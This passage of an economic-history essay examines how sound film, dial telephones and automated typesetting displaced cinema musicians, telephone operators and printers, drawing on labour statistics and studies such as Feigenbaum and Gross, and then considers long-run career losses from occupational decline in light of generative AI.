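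The Depression began in 1929, during the switch to sound films. As audiences shrank, managers cut costs by dropping vaudeville, and the musicians who accompanied it lost their jobs too. Soundtracks could not replace that accompaniment, so sound films did not cause all of the national job losses. The causes were also unclear in Britain, where the Minister of Labour told Parliament in July 1931 that 4,478 people were registered as unemployed musicians, but had no information on how far talking films were responsible (Hansard, 1931).

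### What happened in Washington

To separate the two causes, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) made a second study in Washington, D.C., which it believed the Depression had hurt less than any other city of its size. Every cinema there had switched to sound by the middle of 1930. The cinemas were segregated by race, and the Bureau counted each group separately.

| Theatres | Musicians before | Musicians after | Share lost |
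|---|---|---|---|
| Three large theatres with stage shows | 78 | 61 | 22% |
| Other cinemas for white audiences | 92 | 9 | 90% |
| Cinemas for Black audiences | 23 | 2 | 91% |
| All | 193 | 72 | 63% |

In cinemas without a stage show, nine in ten musicians lost their jobs. Nationally, the number of jobs fell by half, which understates the effect of sound films on musicians in ordinary cinemas, even if the Depression caused part of the decline.

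Sound equipment was first installed in a Washington theatre in December 1927, but the city's white theatres dropped their musicians all at once in October 1930, when the union and the owners signed a new agreement. The old agreement had probably kept some musicians in work for up to three years after the equipment arrived.

The Bureau then traced 101 of the white musicians who had lost their jobs:

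| What they were doing about a year later | Musicians |
|---|---|
| Working full time in music | 11 |
| Working part time in music | 19 |
| Working in another field | 21 |
| No job, supported by family | 13 |
| No job and no support | 9 |
| Had left Washington | 20 |
| Unknown | 8 |

Radio was the main source of new work, but it offered little. In four weeks of April 1931, one Washington station paid 81 musicians a total of $5,086, or about $63 each, which was less than a theatre musician earned in a week. At $80 a week, that would have supported about 16 full-time musicians. The union's president estimated that 500 to 600 people nationwide made a living from radio music.

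Sound film probably destroyed more jobs for musicians than it created for projectionists, although the big cinema chains claimed the opposite. The union that represented projectionists and stagehands grew by only about 7,700 members between 1926 and 1931. In Washington's white cinemas, the number of projectionists and assistants rose only from 103 to 107, but the 34 assistants became full projectionists, and their pay rose from about $15 a week to between $40 and $85. Sound film complemented projectionists' work but replaced musicians' work, and no arrangement existed to move musicians into projectionist jobs.

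### The campaign against the robot

In 1930 the musicians' union founded the Music Defense League to win over audiences with advertisements that showed recorded music as an evil robot, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*. By the end of 1931 it had spent an estimated $1.1 million.

Some newspapers replied that the public was happy with recorded music. One in Wisconsin said it was already as good as most local orchestras, and another in Montana pointed out that it was cheaper and reached isolated towns, Black Gate reports. In a place like Butte, recorded music only had to satisfy cinema audiences used to a pianist, not match the best orchestra in New York.

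Local branches tried other methods. In St. Louis, musicians picketed, toured the city in trucks with loudspeakers and gave an outdoor concert so that people could compare live with mechanical music, according to the history *Labor Troubles*. The New York branch, Local 802 AFM, picketed theatres and handed out placards for shop windows. It argued that its members had lost their jobs "not by machine" but because owners wanted higher profits. Owners could have kept their orchestras, but the machine made it possible to dismiss the musicians and still have music.

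None of this brought the jobs back. Striking musicians could no longer stop the show, because a film with recorded music could play without an orchestra. Harvard Business Reports (1930) noted that sound had weakened musicians' bargaining power in San Francisco and elsewhere.

### Why telephone companies switched to dialling

In 1920 a telephone call needed an operator, who plugged a wire into a switchboard to connect the two lines. Operators were mostly young white women. By the early 1920s AT&T, which ran most of the American network, was the country's largest employer, and about half of its workers were operators.

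Manual switching became harder as the network grew. With N subscribers there are N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, so 100 subscribers have 4,950 and 10,000 have about 50 million. The dial telephone let callers make the connection themselves. Turning the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange to the right line.

Inventors had a working automatic telephone switching system by the 1890s, but AT&T only began to adopt it in the late 1910s. Dial service reached 32 per cent of the company's telephones by 1930, 60 per cent by 1940 and all of them by 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that AT&T had built nearly all its other activities around the operators, so it had to reorganise before it could replace them. The machines also paid for themselves only in larger markets.

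The effect did not show up in national employment figures for years. The number of operators in the telephone industry rose from 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930 because people made many more calls. It then fell to 153,000 by 1940. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) calculated that AT&T's operating companies would have needed 69,421 more operators in 1930 if each operator had handled only as many calls as in 1921.

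### A natural experiment in 261 cities

Small and medium-sized cities usually switched to dialling all at once, in a few minutes, but similar cities switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used these differences in timing to measure how automation affected workers. They found the dates in AT&T's archives and in more than 26,000 newspaper pages, and combined them with full census records from 1910 to 1940.

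Their main comparison covers 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. Larger cities tended to switch earlier, so the analysis allows for different trends in cities of different sizes. Before the switch, young women's employment had followed similar paths in both groups.

After a city switched to dial telephones, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell immediately by 50 to 80 per cent. These jobs had made up about 2 per cent of employment among young, white, American-born women. Since up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, many more women would have held one of these jobs at some point. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the switch may have closed off a first job for 10 to 15 per cent of the age groups most affected.

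### The operators ten years later

Following individual women between censuses is difficult because most changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with family trees that amateur genealogists put online. They followed about 27,000 operators for ten years and compared them with working women of the same age and background who had lived nearby.

Operators in cities that automated were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later than those in cities that didn't. Many operators would have left anyway to marry or have children. In cities that didn't automate, operators were about 24 points more likely than their neighbours to be operators a decade later, so automation removed about a third of the lasting operator careers.

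The switch hurt older operators most. Among those over 25, it reduced the share still working as operators by 12 to 14 percentage points and the share with any job by about 7. So more than half of the older women who lost their careers as operators because of the switch had no paid work. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain.

Former operators who still had jobs worked in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than those of their counterparts in other cities. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation. Their real losses may have been larger. The census did not record wages until 1940, so the study gives every woman in an occupation the same typical pay. This measure misses the seniority a woman lost when she went from senior operator to junior typist.

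A government survey of 78 women who had lost operator jobs in two cities is consistent with this pattern. A year later, 18 worked for the telephone company again, 33 had found jobs elsewhere, many of them after a period of unemployment and at lower pay, and 27 had done neither.

### Why the next generation found work

Young women who reached working age after the switch did better. Their overall employment rate hardly changed, with an estimated rise of 0.03 percentage points, even though the share of young women working as operators had fallen by 0.66 percentage points.

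The margin of error on this result is about 0.84 points either way, so it can't quite rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs. But Feigenbaum and Gross also found no fall in larger cities or among women aged 26 to 35, which makes a fall of that size less likely.

Among young women with jobs, the mix of occupations changed as follows:

| Occupation | Change in share of young women's jobs (percentage points) |
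|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 |
| Restaurant workers | +0.81 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 |
| Office machine operators | +0.05 |

Shares have to add up to 100 per cent, so the share of at least one other occupation had to rise. If the women had spread across all other occupations in proportion to each occupation's size, restaurants would have gained only 0.06 percentage points and secretarial work 0.18.

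Secretarial work paid about as well as operating a switchboard, and restaurant work paid less. Women aged 21 to 25 more often got secretarial jobs, while those aged 16 to 20 went mainly into restaurant work. The typical pay of the younger group's occupations fell by about 2 per cent.

Feigenbaum and Gross reached their explanation by ruling out others. Dialling did not make telephone service cheaper, since companies usually raised their rates when they switched. It saved less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone, far too little to create many jobs. Young white women did not push other groups out of secretarial or restaurant work, and electricity and cars did not arrive at the same time as the dial. Wages in the new jobs did not clearly fall, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a change of 10 per cent in either direction.

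The remaining possibility is that employers found new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in local industries that had never employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. This is the reinstatement effect that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe, and the growth in secretarial jobs is among the better evidence that the effect can happen quickly. Growth in restaurant jobs didn't follow the same pattern, so it may need a different explanation.

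The recovery also depended on local conditions. In the cities that the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the switch. The results were also worse in manufacturing cities, where most employers wanted men. The women in the study had better options than many others at the time. AT&T didn't hire Black operators until after 1940, so the results are weak evidence of how Black operators would have fared.

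The telephone dial automated only the connecting of calls, so women could still move into typing and secretarial jobs. Young Americans whom employers now hire less often for jobs exposed to AI could also find other work, but they have fewer similar jobs to move to because generative AI affects writing, office work and programming at the same time.

### Typesetters and two machines

Compositors once set newspapers by picking metal letters one at a time from a case. The Linotype, which reached American newspapers in 1886, let an operator type on a keyboard while the machine cast each line in hot metal. It was several times faster than setting type by hand, but newspapers became longer and cheaper, the printing trade expanded, and union compositors learned to run the machines.

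Photocomposition, a computer-controlled process that produced text photographically, threatened typesetters in a different way. Once journalists' typing could go straight into the system, nobody needed to set the text a second time.

New York's typographical union held back the new technology for a while. In the 1960s it won a veto over automation machinery, Time magazine reported. When the New York Post wanted to install a typesetting computer, the union demanded half the wage savings, and the paper gave up the machine, according to Time's *Newsmen v. Printers*.

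By 1974 the printers, like the cinema musicians, could no longer shut down their employers by striking. When the union went on strike at the Daily News that May, the paper still printed two million copies a day, according to History of Information. But the printers still had a contract and a reputation for causing trouble, and their leader, Bertram Powers, used both to win concessions in return for accepting automation.

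### The agreement of 1974

On 29 July 1974 the New York Times, the Daily News and other papers reached an agreement with the printers' union that let them automate typesetting as they liked. In return, they guaranteed jobs to 1,785 printers, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. Union members approved the agreement by 1,009 votes to 41. The contract ran for 11 years, but the job guarantee had no end date. One printer, in an account published by History Matters, called the contract "kind of a miracle" and said the guarantee would last "as long as we want to work here".

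The Times set its last issue by Linotype on 2 July 1978, four years after the agreement.

The guarantee protected the printers' jobs, but the skill of a Linotype operator who stayed at the Times was worth much less to any other employer. The guarantee also depended on the newspaper staying in business, and it did not help printers in other cities or young people who would have become apprentices. Time's *New York Goes Modern* predicted that the contract would "radically shrink" the union, because members who retired would not be replaced.

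If the 1,785 printers' ages were spread evenly between 25 and 65, about 45 would retire each year, and retirements alone would reduce their number to roughly 1,300 after 11 years. The publishers would get only part of their savings in the first decade, which they accepted in exchange for labor peace.

The telephone evidence suggests that the 1974 agreement divided the burden sensibly. Older operators who lost their careers often never worked again, while young women who never became operators mostly found other work. The agreement protected the people who had the most to lose and left the burden to those with the most time to adapt. But it depended on an employer who could guarantee jobs for life, and a freelance illustrator with 30 clients has no such employer.

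### What a declining occupation costs over a career

The evidence on telephone operators covers ten years. *Individual consequences of occupational decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2023) followed Swedish workers from 1986 to 2013. It used employment forecasts for each occupation to identify declines that workers could not have expected, and compared people in those occupations with similar workers in other occupations.

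On average, workers in declining occupations lost no more than 2 to 5 per cent of their total earnings over the 28 years, or 7 to 17 months of average pay. The loss came partly from lower earnings while they had jobs, and partly from fewer years in work and more time unemployed or retraining.

The average loss is modest, but losses varied widely. Edin and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the study that workers who initially earned the least in their occupation lost considerably more. An average loss of 4 per cent could mean, for example, that a quarter of workers lost 10 per cent and the rest lost 2 per cent.

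The Swedish results may also understate the losses from sudden replacement. When an occupation shrinks gradually, people have time to retire or move, whereas Washington's cinemas dismissed their musicians in a single month. The study also includes declines that technology didn't cause.

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, compared the text of American patents with descriptions of job tasks to find out which workers each invention affected, and linked the results to official earnings records. They separated labour-saving technology, which does a worker's tasks, from labour-augmenting technology, which helps the worker do them.

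Kogan and colleagues found that labour-saving technology lowered the earnings of workers exposed to it. The losses occurred among blue-collar and white-collar workers, the young and the old, and people with high and low pay compared with their peers. An earlier version of their paper also linked this technology to a higher risk of losing a job.

Where technology augmented labour, total pay in the affected groups rose, mostly because employers hired more people. New entrants earned more, but existing workers earned less, especially if they were older, better paid or in white-collar jobs. Kogan and colleagues think experienced workers lost pay because much of their skill was specific to older tools. A tool can therefore increase demand for an occupation as a whole and still devalue the skills of the people already in it.

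The lowest earners appear to lose most in the Swedish study, while in the American one it is often the highest earners. The difference may arise because the studies describe different situations. Employers in a shrinking occupation may keep their best people and let the weakest go. When an occupation grows around a new tool, the best-paid workers have the most to lose, because newcomers can learn the tool without having spent 20 years on the old method. That would also fit the freelance platforms, where a strong record did not protect writers and designers after the new tools arrived.
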